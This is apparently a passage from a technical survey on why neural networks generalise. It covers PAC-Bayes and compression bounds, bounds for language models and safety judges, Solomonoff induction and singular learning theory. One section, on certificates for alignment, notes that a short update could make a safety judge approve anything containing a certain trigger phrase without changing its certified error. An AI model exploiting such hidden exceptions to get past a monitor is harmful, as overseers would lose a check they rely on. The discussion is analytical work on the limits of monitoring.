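Zhang and colleagues concluded that several established measures, including the VC dimension, *Rademacher complexity* and *uniform stability*, could not explain generalisation in these networks. Rademacher complexity measures how well the best rule in a class can match coin-flip labels on the training inputs. It is close to its maximum for a class that can match almost any labels, and the resulting bound is vacuous. Uniform stability measures how much replacing one training example can change a learner's losses in the worst case, so it does not depend on the actual labels either. *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2026) credits Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) with the more general result that,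 in deep learning, any bound that covers every model in a set fixed before seeing the data must be vacuous, because such a set contains models that memorise noise.

None of this excludes a bound that uses something that did differ between the two runs, such as the trained weights.

### Bounds that use the trained network

Researchers have proposed many such bounds and measures. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) compared more than 40 measures on over 10,000 trained networks and found some promising and others surprisingly poor. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) then examined 24 measures across many experimental settings. Each measure always got the direction of change in generalisation wrong in at least one setting.

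In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) asked whether a fully satisfactory bound is possible. A bound is *tight* if it is close to the true error rate, and *uniformly tight* if it is tight for every combination of learning algorithm and data distribution.

The ten-input case illustrates the difficulty. Suppose an evaluator receives the three labelled examples and a rule h that fits them, and has to estimate h's error rate over all ten inputs. The algorithm may output h whenever the examples allow it, and h may happen to be the correct labelling, in which case the error rate is zero. Or the algorithm could have picked h at random from the 128 rules that fit, in which case the expected error rate is 35 per cent. The evaluator sees the same examples and the same rule either way, so must give the same estimate in both cases. The best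 compromise is 17.5 per cent, which is off by 17.5 percentage points in each case.

The theorem generalises this to any class with a large VC dimension d and any sample size n of at most d/2. Every estimator that sees only the training set and the learned rule is off by at least about (d − n)/4d for roughly half of the combinations of algorithm and distribution that the theorem considers. When n is d/2, the bound is 12.5 percentage points. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so the theorem applies if d is at least 100,000. A construction by Zhang and colleagues shows that a two-layer network with about 202,000 weights meets this condition.

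The theorem therefore rules out uniformly tight bounds that depend only on the training set, the learned rule and the hypothesis class. Gastpar and colleagues put most familiar bounds in this category, including those based on VC dimension, the size of the weights or the flatness of the training loss around the solution, though they acknowledge that others may classify some of these differently. The theorem does not make any of these bounds false, or show that a particular bound is loose for a particular network on particular data. A bound could be tight on all real photographs and still not be uniformly tight, because it is loose on labellings that never occur in practice.

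Telling the evaluator which algorithm produced the rule sometimes helps. If the algorithm ignores its data and always outputs the same rule, the training error is a good estimate of the error rate, for the same reason that the office's test on 1,000 fresh messages worked. For algorithms that do learn, Gastpar and colleagues prove a trade-off. Their example uses *parity functions*, each of which outputs whether a fixed subset of the input bits contains an odd number of ones. Two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so a learned parity function is either perfect or no better than guessing. An algorithm biased towards one family of parities succeeds when the true rule belongs to that family. When it does not, a small sample may still fit a member of the family, and the algorithm then returns a useless rule with zero training error. For algorithms with such a bias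 and fewer examples than input bits, any estimate of the error rate can be off by at least 25 percentage points with a probability of at least 14 per cent. In a version with eleven labels, the estimate can be off by 45 points with a probability above 40 per cent, which is not much better than choosing between "perfect" and "useless" at random.

Whether this trade-off affects ordinary image classifiers is less clear. Neural networks can represent parities, and some special architectures can learn suitable families of them by gradient descent, but classifying photographs is not a parity problem. *A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events* (2026) reports that follow-up work extends the result to suitable biases within any class of VC dimension d, provided n is at most √d/10. With 50,000 examples, d would have to be at least 250 billion. The small Inception network,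 with its weights stored in 32 bits each, has a VC dimension of at most 53 million, so this extension does not apply to it.

In *Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2025) ask which algorithms have tight bounds on a given collection of distributions, and no longer require tightness on every distribution. Some inductive biases make an algorithm too unstable to have a tight bound, while algorithms whose loss is stable enough do have one. To use these results, someone still has to specify which distributions belong in the collection.

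The 2023 paper recommends that anyone who proposes a bound for large networks either name the distributions on which the bound is meant to be tight or state an assumption about the algorithm that implies the algorithm cannot learn families like the parities above. The theorems cover only estimators that use the training set alone, so they do not apply to a test on held-out data, such as the office's.

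### Guarantees relative to a hypothesis class

Sterkenburg and Grünwald object to the sceptical use of the no-free-lunch theorems. These theorems treat a learner as a fixed map from data to predictions, but many standard methods also need a hypothesis class, which the user chooses for each problem. One such method picks the rule with the lowest training error, which by the agnostic guarantee above leads towards the best rule in the class. By the same mathematics, picking the rule with the highest training error leads towards the worst one, so there is a good reason to prefer the first method, even though neither works for every class.

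This convincingly answers the claim that all learning algorithms are equally justified, but it does not explain why neural networks generalise, since the guarantee is vacuous for large networks. Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge that their argument does not fully explain why inductive methods succeed, and that separating the method from the hypothesis class is itself contentious in deep learning. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) also holds that a method can be justified relative to a hypothesis class, although no class is justified absolutely.

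They acknowledge a limit to what the necessity argument can prove, drawing on the philosopher Elliott Sober's warning about Hume's treatment of induction. Every inference needs some assumption, but it does not follow that all inferences need the same one. Networks might generalise on photographs because of one property of the data and on text because of another.

### Real data are not uniformly random

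Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, use measurements to challenge the uniform average. Writing down one of ten labels for each of 50,000 images takes about 166,000 bits. If the labels were uniformly random, the chance that any program could save k of those bits would be at most 2^(1 − k), so saving even 100 bits would be practically impossible. A trained classifier can save that many, because someone who has the images can reconstruct the labels from a compressed copy of the network and a list of corrections. Goldblum and colleagues found large savings on CIFAR-10 and on most of the tabular data sets they tried, so they could reject the hypothesis of uniformly random labels with extremely high confidence.

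Goldblum and colleagues argue that the structure shared by real data sets removes the limits that the no-free-lunch theorems impose. This is a good reply to anyone who infers from those theorems that every problem needs a specially designed learner. But the argument assumes that real labels have short descriptions, so it does not refute the claim that an explanation needs an assumption about data. They also prove their own no-free-lunch theorem, which shows that no classifier with a short description can fit a large set of uniformly random labels noticeably better than guessing.

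### Wilson's objection

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, denies that the random-label experiment revealed a gap in the theory: "understanding deep learning does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". VC dimension and Rademacher complexity penalise a class for everything it could fit. Wilson prefers an older kind of bound that depends on the rule the learner actually found. Before seeing the data, the theorist gives every rule h a weight P(h), with the weights adding up to at most 1. Then, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, every rule satisfies

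R(h) ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

One choice is to halve the weight for every additional bit in the rule's description. A rule that fits 50,000 random CIFAR-10 labels perfectly needs about 166,000 bits, because the labels can be recovered from the rule and the images. With δ = 0.05, the bound is 107 per cent, which is vacuous, as it should be for random labels. With the true labels, a network can fit the data and still compress well. Wilson cites a bound of 16.6 per cent on the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of parameters. In a later version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues proposed that any good measure should differ between natural and randomised data, as this one does.

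Wilson also shows that other kinds of model behave this way. A polynomial of degree 150, with a penalty that grows with the order of each term, can fit pure noise exactly but still gives a reasonable description of simple structured data. Zhang and colleagues had reported that a kernel method, which predicts from the similarity between inputs, fitted the MNIST training labels exactly without regularisation and had a test error of only 1.2 per cent. The argument about data therefore applies to flexible learners in general.

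Wilson is right that existing theory can distinguish the two runs once training is over. This is compatible with the proof above, since his bound uses the learned rule. But whether his bound is small depends on the data, as with the earlier bound based on program length. Some rule with a large weight has to fit the data, and training has to find it. To explain why this happens, Wilson claims that naturally occurring data and neural networks are both biased towards low *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces something. Wilson and Shah therefore agree on the narrow point that an explanation must refer to the data.

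The theorem of Gastpar and colleagues also applies to Wilson's bound, because once P is fixed in advance, the bound depends only on the training set and the learned rule. If an algorithm happens to output a correct rule that has no short description, the rule's error rate is zero but its bound is loose. Wilson could reasonably answer that nobody needs a tight bound for a lucky guess, and Gastpar and colleagues accept that one can regard uniform tightness as unimportant.

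*My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, a post by an alignment researcher, makes a related complaint about the theory that Hoogland presents. By one of that theory's theorems, a Bayesian learner will generalise well relative to its own prior. According to the post, this result is almost uninformative unless we also believe that the prior matches the problems likely to arise in the real world. Wilson's bound is stronger in this respect because it holds for the actual data distribution even if the weights P(h) are badly chosen, although bad weights make it loose.

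### What the argument leaves open

None of the objections removes the need for an assumption about how labels relate to images, but many different assumptions could meet that need. *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) gives a bound that depends on the Rényi entropy of the data distribution, a measure of how widely its probability is spread. In *Architecture independent generalization bounds for overparametrized deep ReLU networks* (2025), the error depends on how closely subsets of the training data approximate the test data. *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (2025) assumes a gap between the classes. Showing that some assumption is necessary gives no reason to choose one of these over another.

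How strong the assumption must be remains open. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still fitted the training set perfectly, and the test error rose steadily towards 90 per cent as the share of random labels grew. The assumed property must therefore come in degrees, and a network can benefit from data that have it only partly.

Some natural assumptions about data are too weak to explain generalisation, such as the assumption that labels have very low Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that a very short program can produce them. Suppose that a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input in a fixed but practically unpredictable way, computed each photograph's label from its pixels. A short program would then produce every label, but as far as anyone knows, a network trained on these labels would do no better than guessing on new photographs.

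## Bounds computed from a trained network

Wilson's bound can distinguish true labels from random ones because a theorist computes it from the trained network. Bounds of this kind assume only that the examples are i.i.d., so the theorist doesn't have to assume in advance that photographs have any particular property.

### The compression bound

The simplest measurement is the network's length C in bits, after compression with a code that the theorist fixed before seeing the data. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, every network satisfies

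test error ≤ training error + √((C ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n),

where n is the number of training examples and the test error is the error rate on D. This is Wilson's bound with a weight of 2^(−C) for each network. The proof takes three steps.

1. Pick one network before seeing the data. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent draws, its training error falls more than t below its true error rate with a probability of at most e^(−2nt²).
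2. Allow each network a failure probability of δ × 2^(−C), so that longer networks get a smaller allowance. Setting e^(−2nt²) equal to this and solving for t gives the square root in the bound.
3. If no codeword is the beginning of another, the values of 2^(−C) for all networks add up to at most 1. The chance that the bound fails for even one network is therefore at most δ.

With the 60,000 training images of MNIST and δ = 0.01, a network that compresses to 5,000 bits has a bound of about 0.17 on the gap between its training error and true error. If it fits the training set perfectly, its true error rate is at most about 17 per cent. A network that has memorised 60,000 random ten-way labels needs about 199,000 bits, so its bound is 1.07, which is vacuous because an error rate can't exceed 1. To lower the bound to five percentage points, a network would have to compress to about 426 bits,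 or 53 characters of plain text.

The code has to be fixed before training, because otherwise someone could design one afterward that encodes the finished network in a single bit. But it can include anything that does not depend on the training examples, such as the network's design, the random seed for its initial weights, or even a pretrained model.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

The general form is the *PAC-Bayes* bound, which David McAllester introduced in 1999. It replaces the code with a probability distribution P over networks, which the theorist fixes before seeing the data, and the single trained network with a distribution Q, which the theorist may choose afterwards. Each prediction uses a network drawn at random from Q. A simplified version is

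error of Q ≤ training error of Q + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ)) / (2(n − 1))).

KL(Q‖P), the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, is the average of ln(Q/P) over networks drawn from Q, and measures how much Q differs from P. If Q puts all its probability on one network, the divergence is ln(1/P), which equals C ln 2 for the code above. Substituting this value gives the compression bound again, apart from a small logarithmic term.

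Spreading Q out helps when the exact weights do not matter. Suppose P gives equal probability to 1,000 settings of one weight. Choosing a single setting adds ln 1,000, or 6.9, to the divergence. If 100 settings work equally well, Q can be spread evenly over them and add only ln 10, or 2.3.

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, used this freedom to obtain what were, to their knowledge, the first non-vacuous bounds for networks with many more parameters than training examples. They trained networks on 55,000 MNIST images to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9. They centred P on the random initial weights and then adjusted Q, a bell-shaped distribution around the trained weights, to make the bound as small as possible. For a network with 471,000 parameters, the divergence was 5,144 and the bound was 16.1 per cent, while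 the randomised network's measured test error was 3.4 per cent. (They used a tighter formula than the one above, which would give a bound of about 24 per cent.) Across six networks with up to 2.4 million parameters, the bounds ranged from 16.1 to 22.3 per cent. When they trained a 471,000-parameter network on random labels, the divergence rose to 201,131 and the square-root term alone was 1.35.

These PAC-Bayes guarantees cover a network whose weights change randomly with every prediction, and converting them into guarantees for one fixed network can make them useless. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019), Nagarajan and Kolter construct a case where the learned classifier makes almost no errors but a converted PAC-Bayes bound is close to 1. Compression bounds need no conversion because they apply to a fixed network.

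*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) extended the compression approach to networks of practical size, but described its bounds as "far from tight". Its example of a useful result was a hypothetical network with 90 per cent training accuracy and 70 per cent test accuracy that compresses to 30 KiB, about a tenth of the compressed size the paper achieved. With 1.28 million images, the formula above would bound the gap between training and test accuracy at 26 percentage points, compared with a true gap of 20.

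### Text is not i.i.d.

Each word of a text depends on the words before it, so a language model's training tokens (words and word fragments) are not independent examples. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) therefore treats each document as one example. A model's loss on a document is the average number of bits per token needed to encode the document using the model's predictions. This loss has no upper limit, so the paper imposes one by mixing the predictions with a small amount of uniform guessing.

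Counting documents leaves far fewer examples than counting tokens, so a non-vacuous bound requires a model with an extremely short description. Lotfi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, in which a short list of numbers determined all the changes to the initial weights. Its bound was non-vacuous, but it often wrote ungrammatical text. Its loss on held-out documents was 10.53 bits per token, compared with 4.35 for an ordinary GPT-2, whose bound was vacuous.

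*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) counts individual tokens as data points, and its theorem does not require them to be independent. At each position in the training text, the theorem compares the actual loss with the loss expected if the next token were redrawn from the true distribution, given everything before it. The running sum of these differences is a *martingale*, a process whose next step averages zero whatever came before, and it obeys an inequality much like Hoeffding's. With 1.2 trillion tokens, even large models have a short enough description to give a meaningful bound if their weights are rounded to two bits each.

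| Work | One example is | Model | Bound, bits per token | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lotfi and colleagues, 2023 | a document | GPT-2, 124 million parameters, specially compressed | 12.12 | 15.62 |
| Lotfi and colleagues, 2023 | a document | GPT-2, 124 million, ordinary | 70.76 | 15.62 |
| Lotfi and colleagues, 2024 | a token | GPT-2, 124 million, rounded | 7.61 | 15.62 |
| Lotfi and colleagues, 2024 | a token | LLaMA2, 7 billion, rounded | 4.28 | 14.97 |
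| Lotfi and colleagues, 2024 | a token | LLaMA2, 70 billion, rounded | 6.39 | 14.97 |

The bounds in the lower three rows are much better partly because they cover only new next tokens in contexts from the training text, not new contexts.

Lotfi and colleagues reply that the next token is often hard to predict even in a familiar context, so a model cannot do well on redrawn tokens by memorising. They estimated the loss on redrawn tokens for GPT-2 models of several sizes and found a 97.9 per cent correlation with accuracy on other tasks. Larger models tend to do better on both, which weakens this evidence. A comparison with Markov chains, which predict each token from a fixed number of preceding ones, is more convincing. The best bound for a Markov chain was 10.5 bits, so simple word statistics cannot account for GPT-2's 7.6 bits.

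In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) keep the token-by-token approach but use an inequality that becomes tighter when losses vary less. They tested it on Pythia, a family of models with public training data, at about twenty training tokens per parameter. In their worked example, the gap is about 1.8 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The training loss is about 2 nats, and random guessing would give a loss of about 11.

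The bound improves with model size because larger models' losses vary less and rounding their weights degrades them less. However, its largest term depends on the model's size in bits per training token, which does not fall if every weight takes four bits. Finzi and colleagues therefore estimate the information in a model differently. They imagine a sender and a receiver with identical untrained models. The sender encodes each token using the current model, and both then train on that token. By the end, the receiver has both the text and the trained model. The number of bits sent, minus the number needed to encode the text with the final model, estimates how much information training put into the model. For Pythia, this grew roughly with the square root of the number of parameters, and so more slowly than the amount of text. However, the subtraction relies on an estimate, and at Pythia's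 sizes the resulting bounds are weaker than those from counting the bits in the weights.

### Small updates to a frozen model

The tightest recent bounds concern fine-tuning, in which developers adapt an existing model. Only the update adds to C, because the base model can be part of the code. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) applies this to models that learn by generating answers for a program to check. Because the models sample their answers randomly, the paper treats the random draws behind each answer as a second input alongside the prompt.

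The theorem does not restrict how training finds the update. Zhu and colleagues could therefore train a teacher with a large update to a four-billion-parameter base model, then train a student to imitate the teacher with an update that was, on average, 14,796 times more compressible. The student kept 84 to 97 per cent of the teacher's accuracy on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. Its guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 per cent below what it achieved, but above the base model's accuracy in all four domains.

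*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) applies the method to language models that read a prompt and a response and judge whether the response is safe. The most compact updates store one or a few numbers per layer and share a single scaling factor. For one judge with eight billion parameters, sharing the factor shortened the update from 576 bits to 80.

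On BeaverTails, a data set with about 300,000 labelled examples, these updates guarantee an error rate of at most 16.9 to 22.6 per cent, depending on the judge. A standard fine-tuning method gave test errors 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points lower, but its updates took at least 800,000 bits and its bounds were vacuous. The bound loosens quickly when data are scarce. For one judge, the bound was 22.6 per cent and the test error was 21.3 per cent on BeaverTails. On a benchmark with 792 examples, that judge's bound was 39.4 per cent and its test error was 20.4 per cent.

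Lamb and colleagues require a base model that does not depend on the examples used to compute the certificate. If its pretraining text included those examples, P would depend on the data and the theorem would not apply. Developers do not always publish their pretraining data, so it can be hard to check whether it included a public benchmark.

A held-out test avoids much of the work of computing a PAC-Bayes bound. According to *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026), the best PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks are significantly weaker than estimates from held-out data. PAC-Bayes bounds compare better for the judges, but even there, on the two smallest benchmarks, held-out bounds became the tighter ones once Lamb and colleagues set aside about a tenth of the data. On BeaverTails, the two kinds of bound stayed within three percentage points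 of each other. A PAC-Bayes bound is most useful to a developer who has too few labelled examples to spare any for testing.

### Certifying and explaining

A compression bound connects a low error rate to a short description, which the office's test on fresh messages does not do. This connection is why *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) could argue that compression alone explains many of the ways networks generalise when trained on structured data.

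That argument does not explain why training on structured data leads to a compressible network. The theorem holds equally for true labels, random labels and the hash-function labels above, and does not predict which of them will give a compressible network. Finding out whether C is 5,000 or 199,000 requires training the network and compressing it. The fact about the world that the necessity argument requires is therefore measured rather than assumed.

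Finzi and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They estimate the information in a model from its training curve, but they do not explain why the curve has the shape that makes the estimate low. In a talk recorded by the University of Oxford, a co-author of *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* made the related point that researchers lack good tools for measuring how hard the data are.

*Position* (2025), an audit of generalisation measures, argues that ordinary networks reach almost zero training error, whereas a tight compression bound may rely on a compressed network with much higher training error. Such a bound may tell us more about the compression method than about the original network. This criticism is fair for the document-level GPT-2 result, where compression more than doubled the loss. It applies less to the safety judges, because a developer can deploy the compressed judge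 itself.

Comparing bounds across data sets can provide evidence about which structure in the data matters. When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the tokens within each training sequence, the bound on picking the right next token became vacuous, but the bound on including it among the model's top 100 guesses did not. Word order evidently helped make the first bound non-vacuous on the original text, but the comparison does not show how training used it.

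### The value of a certificate for alignment

An alignment researcher who wants a guarantee may not mind the missing explanation, because a proven limit on a safety judge's average error helps in deciding how much to rely on the judge. But a judge with a proven limit of 16.9 per cent could still miss every response of one dangerous kind, if that kind makes up a tenth of the data.

Giving rare disasters more weight does not solve this, because the square-root term in the compression bound grows in proportion to the largest possible loss. Counting one missed catastrophe as 1,000 ordinary errors makes that term 1,000 times larger. The number of examples also limits how low the bound can go. Even if a judge required no description and made no mistakes on 300,567 examples, we could only conclude with 95 per cent confidence that its error rate was below about one in 100,000. If it screened ten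 million responses a day, up to about 100 errors a day would be consistent with the certificate.

These bounds apply only to responses like those in the training data, and Lamb and colleagues note that a change to the monitored model, its system prompt or the mix of prompts requires a new certificate. An update with a short description can still cause harm on unfamiliar inputs. For example, it might make the judge approve anything that contains a certain phrase. If the phrase never occurs in the training data, this exception doesn't change the training error, and it may take few extra bits to store. Adding 100 bits to a 5,000-bit update would raise the BeaverTails bound by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

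## Simplicity as the assumption about the world

The bounds computed from a trained network are useful only if training produces a network with a short description. The usual explanation of why it does is that real data come from simple processes, but the hash-function labels above show that training must also favour functions that are simple in the same sense as the data.

### Solomonoff induction

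In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a method of prediction that favours short programs by design. Imagine a universal computer U, one that can run any program, and feed it random coin flips as its program. The probability that its output starts with the bit string x is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|),

where |p| is the length of program p in bits. The sum runs over all programs that make U print x first, leaving out any that merely extend another on the list. A 50-bit program that prints 010101 for ever adds 2^(−50) to the probability of that pattern, while a program that has to store 1,000 arbitrary bits adds at most 2^(−1,000). To predict the next bit, the learner compares M for x followed by 0 with M for x followed by 1.

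For a source μ, the Kolmogorov complexity K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that computes its probabilities. In 1978, as *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) recounts, Solomonoff proved that the learner's total error is finite for every computable source. If m_t is the learner's probability that bit t is a 1, and μ_t is the true probability, then

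expected value of Σ (m_t − μ_t)² ≤ (ln 2 / 2) · K(μ).

The proof resembles the one for Hedge. One of the programs in the sum computes μ, so M(x) is at least 2^(−K(μ)) μ(x) for every string x, an inequality that appears in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*. Taking logarithms shows that the learner's total logarithmic loss exceeds that of μ by at most K(μ) ln 2 on average. The expected excess at each step is at least twice the squared error, which gives the bound.

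For a source with K = 1,000 bits, the total is at most about 347, so the typical (root mean square) error over a million predictions is at most 0.019. If the source is deterministic and the learner always predicts the likelier bit, each mistake at least halves M for the sequence so far. Since M never falls below 2^(−1,000), the learner makes at most 1,000 mistakes, however long the sequence is.

The theorem does not require i.i.d. data, but it assumes that the source is computable, which is a realisability assumption. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, prove similar bounds for any Bayesian mixture of hypotheses, requiring only that the class contain the true environment. The class of all computable sources is enormous, but infra-Bayesians object that an agent inside the world cannot hold a complete model of it.

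The theorem also does not specify which computer to use as U. Switching computers adds the length of an interpreter to K(μ), and someone could construct a machine on which every useful program needs a million extra bits. The bound for the 1,000-bit source would then rise from 347 to about 347,000. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that the method succeeds in the limit even with a terrible choice of machine, but a guarantee in the limit would not help an office with 10,000 messages. Finally, nobody can run the method exactly, because M is incomputable.

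Given enough examples, Solomonoff's learner would learn even the hash-function labels, with a total error limited by the length of the hash program. Networks presumably would not learn them, so if networks do prefer simplicity, their preference must be of a different kind.

### From random weights to functions

Counting programs gives an informal reason to expect such a preference. Suppose a computer runs only programs of exactly 1,000 bits. A function that needs 100 bits leaves 900 to fill arbitrarily, so 2^900 programs compute it, whereas a function that needs 500 bits has only 2^500. In *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, a discussion among the researchers Lucius Bushnaq, Kaarel Hänni and Dmitry Vaintrob, Bushnaq suggests that in networks, too, exponentially more parameter settings produce a simple function than a complicated one.

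The *parameter-function map* makes this idea precise. It takes each setting of a network's parameters to the function the network computes with them. If we draw the parameters at random, as developers do before training, the map gives every function f a probability P(f). A strong bias in P(f) could explain which functions training finds, if training resembles random drawing.

*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) tested that condition. It compared stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which bases each step on a small batch of examples, with an imaginary procedure that draws parameters at random until a draw fits all the training data. The tests used two-class problems and counted two networks as the same function if they gave the same labels to a fixed set of test inputs.

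For each experiment, they trained between 10,000 and a million networks from random starting weights, stopping each one when it first fitted the whole training set. They then counted how often each labelling of the test inputs appeared. Random drawing is far too slow, so they estimated its results with Gaussian processes, a mathematical model of random networks that becomes exact as the layers become infinitely wide.

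The two sets of probabilities agreed closely for several kinds of network and for data sets of digits, clothing and film reviews. Under random drawing, the probabilities of functions that fitted the training data varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and a tiny fraction of functions, with low complexity and low error, had most of the total probability. SGD mostly found these same functions. The choice of optimiser and the batch size made slight but measurable differences, though changing the learning rate could compensate for a change in batch size. Mingard and colleagues concluded that the bias comes mainly from the map rather than from SGD.

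This conclusion depends on the Gaussian-process approximation and, for the usual classification loss, on a further approximation. They also cite Wenzel and colleagues, who found larger differences using another approximation of finite-width Bayesian networks. Mingard's doctoral thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (2025), limits the agreement to wide networks and links its breakdown to *feature learning*, in which a network develops new internal features during training. Large modern networks learn features, so the result is less secure for them.

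### Weakening the bias

Even if training follows the map, some other property of networks might explain their good predictions. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) tests this possibility by changing the strength of the bias and measuring the effect on generalisation.

Their networks learned functions of seven yes-or-no inputs. These inputs have 128 combinations, so each function can be written as a string of 128 bits, and the researchers measured its complexity with a method from data compression. They trained each network on 64 combinations and had it predict the outputs for the other 64. About 18 quintillion functions fit any such training set.

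The networks had ten layers and used tanh, an S-shaped activation function. With tanh, the spread σ of the random starting weights controls the bias towards simple functions. When σ is large, small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, and random weights produce complicated functions more often. Networks with σ = 1 and σ = 8 both fitted the training data perfectly, but those with σ = 8 generalised much worse on simple targets. On very complex targets, both generalised poorly.

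This happens because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, while the probability of each one falls roughly as 2^(−aK). If a = 1, the two cancel, and a random network is about as likely to have a complexity of 100 as of 50. If a = 0.8, there are 2^50 times as many functions at complexity 100 and each is only 2^40 times less likely, so the network is 1,024 times as likely to have a complexity of 100 as of 50. With σ = 8, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function, but this was not enough to offset the greater number of complex functions.

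In another experiment, the researchers discarded every function above a complexity cut-off. As they raised the cut-off, the error grew steadily for a learner that chose at random among the functions that fitted the data. The error of the networks with σ = 1 barely changed once the cut-off had passed the complexity of the target. Their bias toward simple functions limited the error, as a small hypothesis class does in PAC theory.

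Changing σ might also have affected how well SGD searches, but Mingard and colleagues predicted the results without reference to SGD. They multiplied the starting probability of each complexity level by (1 − ε)^m, the chance that a function with error rate ε fits m random examples. They took ε from the functions with the lowest error at each level. The product closely matched the complexities of the functions SGD found, which is good evidence that the bias causes the difference in these small networks.

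For images the evidence is only suggestive. The preprint of the same paper, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), reports that a larger σ and more layers also worsened generalisation on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Giving a quarter or half of the MNIST training images wrong labels narrowed the gap between the networks. But these systems were too large for the calculation with (1 − ε)^m. The experiment also works only with certain networks, because σ hardly affects the bias in networks with the more common ReLU activation. The researchers also did not find a way to make the bias much stronger.

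They set out to explain why large networks generalise at all, and leave aside why one network does better than another. They also infer from the success of networks that real data cannot be too complex. That inference is reasonable, but using it to explain the success would be circular. The experiments with seven inputs avoid this problem because the researchers chose the target and measured its complexity beforehand.

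### The learning coefficient

*Singular learning theory*, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, approaches the same question through geometry. It describes Bayesian learners in which many parameter settings can produce the same function, as they do in neural networks. Its central quantity is the *learning coefficient* λ. If a parameter setting is the best in its neighbourhood, and V(t) is the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within t of its own, then for small t, V(t) shrinks roughly in proportion to t^λ. Halving t therefore multiplies the volume by about 2^(−λ), so specifying a setting twice as close to the best loss takes about λ extra bits.

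In the 2024 AXRP interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, gives a simple example. If the loss near the best setting is a sum of squares, one for each of ten parameters, λ is 10/2 = 5. If only eight of the ten parameters affect the loss, λ is 4.

After a large number n of examples, a Bayesian learner assigns probability to regions of parameter space mainly according to n × loss + λ ln n, with more going to regions where this sum is smaller. Suppose one region has a loss 0.01 nats higher than another but a λ lower by 10. The learner favours the region with lower λ until it has seen about 9,100 examples, and then favours the one with lower loss.

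The theory also predicts the error on new data. In the form that Murfet used in his debate with Joar Skalse,

G(n) = L0 + (λ + ν)/n,

where G(n) is the expected loss on new examples from the same distribution, L0 is roughly the loss of the best parameters in the region, and ν is the *singular fluctuation*, which reflects how much the model's predictions vary among the parameter settings that remain plausible. In an ordinary statistical model with ten parameters and no redundancy, λ and ν are both 5, so after 1,000 examples the loss is about 0.01 nats above L0. Redundancy can make the excess much smaller than the number of parameters would suggest.

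### Skalse's criticism and Murfet's reply

Skalse, a co-author of *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, published *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* in November 2023. Among other things, he criticised Hoogland's *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick* (2023), which, as Skalse quoted it, equated more complex singularities with simpler functions and better generalisation. Skalse replied that a learner's inductive bias comes from its prior and its parameter-function map, and that the theory leaves out both. He concluded that, without further assumptions, a low λ does not imply a simple function.

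His example was a polynomial with 15 parameters. When Murfet discussed it, it had the form

f(x) = θ1 + θ2θ3x + θ4θ5θ6x² + θ7θ8θ9θ10x³ + θ11θ12θ13θ14θ15x⁴.

Suppose the only data point is x = 1, y = 1. The constant function 1 and the function x⁴ both fit it, and most people would consider the constant simpler. Skalse claimed that such a learner can lean towards the more complicated function, because more directions in parameter space leave that function unchanged. Another reader objected that in this polynomial the constant leaves the parameters the most freedom. Skalse agreed that he had put the parameters the wrong way round and corrected the post.

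Murfet wrote that he was not sure which solution had the lower λ, and he did not verify the coefficients. If the inputs take enough different values to tell the functions apart, λ is 5/2 for every function in the family, in either order. This is because requiring a product of five parameters to equal 0, or to equal 1, removes one dimension, so each of the five coefficients contributes 1/2. Requiring a product to equal 0 rather than 1 makes V(t) larger, but only by powers of ln(1/t). With the order reversed, this difference favours x⁴, as Skalse intended, but much more weakly than a difference in λ would.

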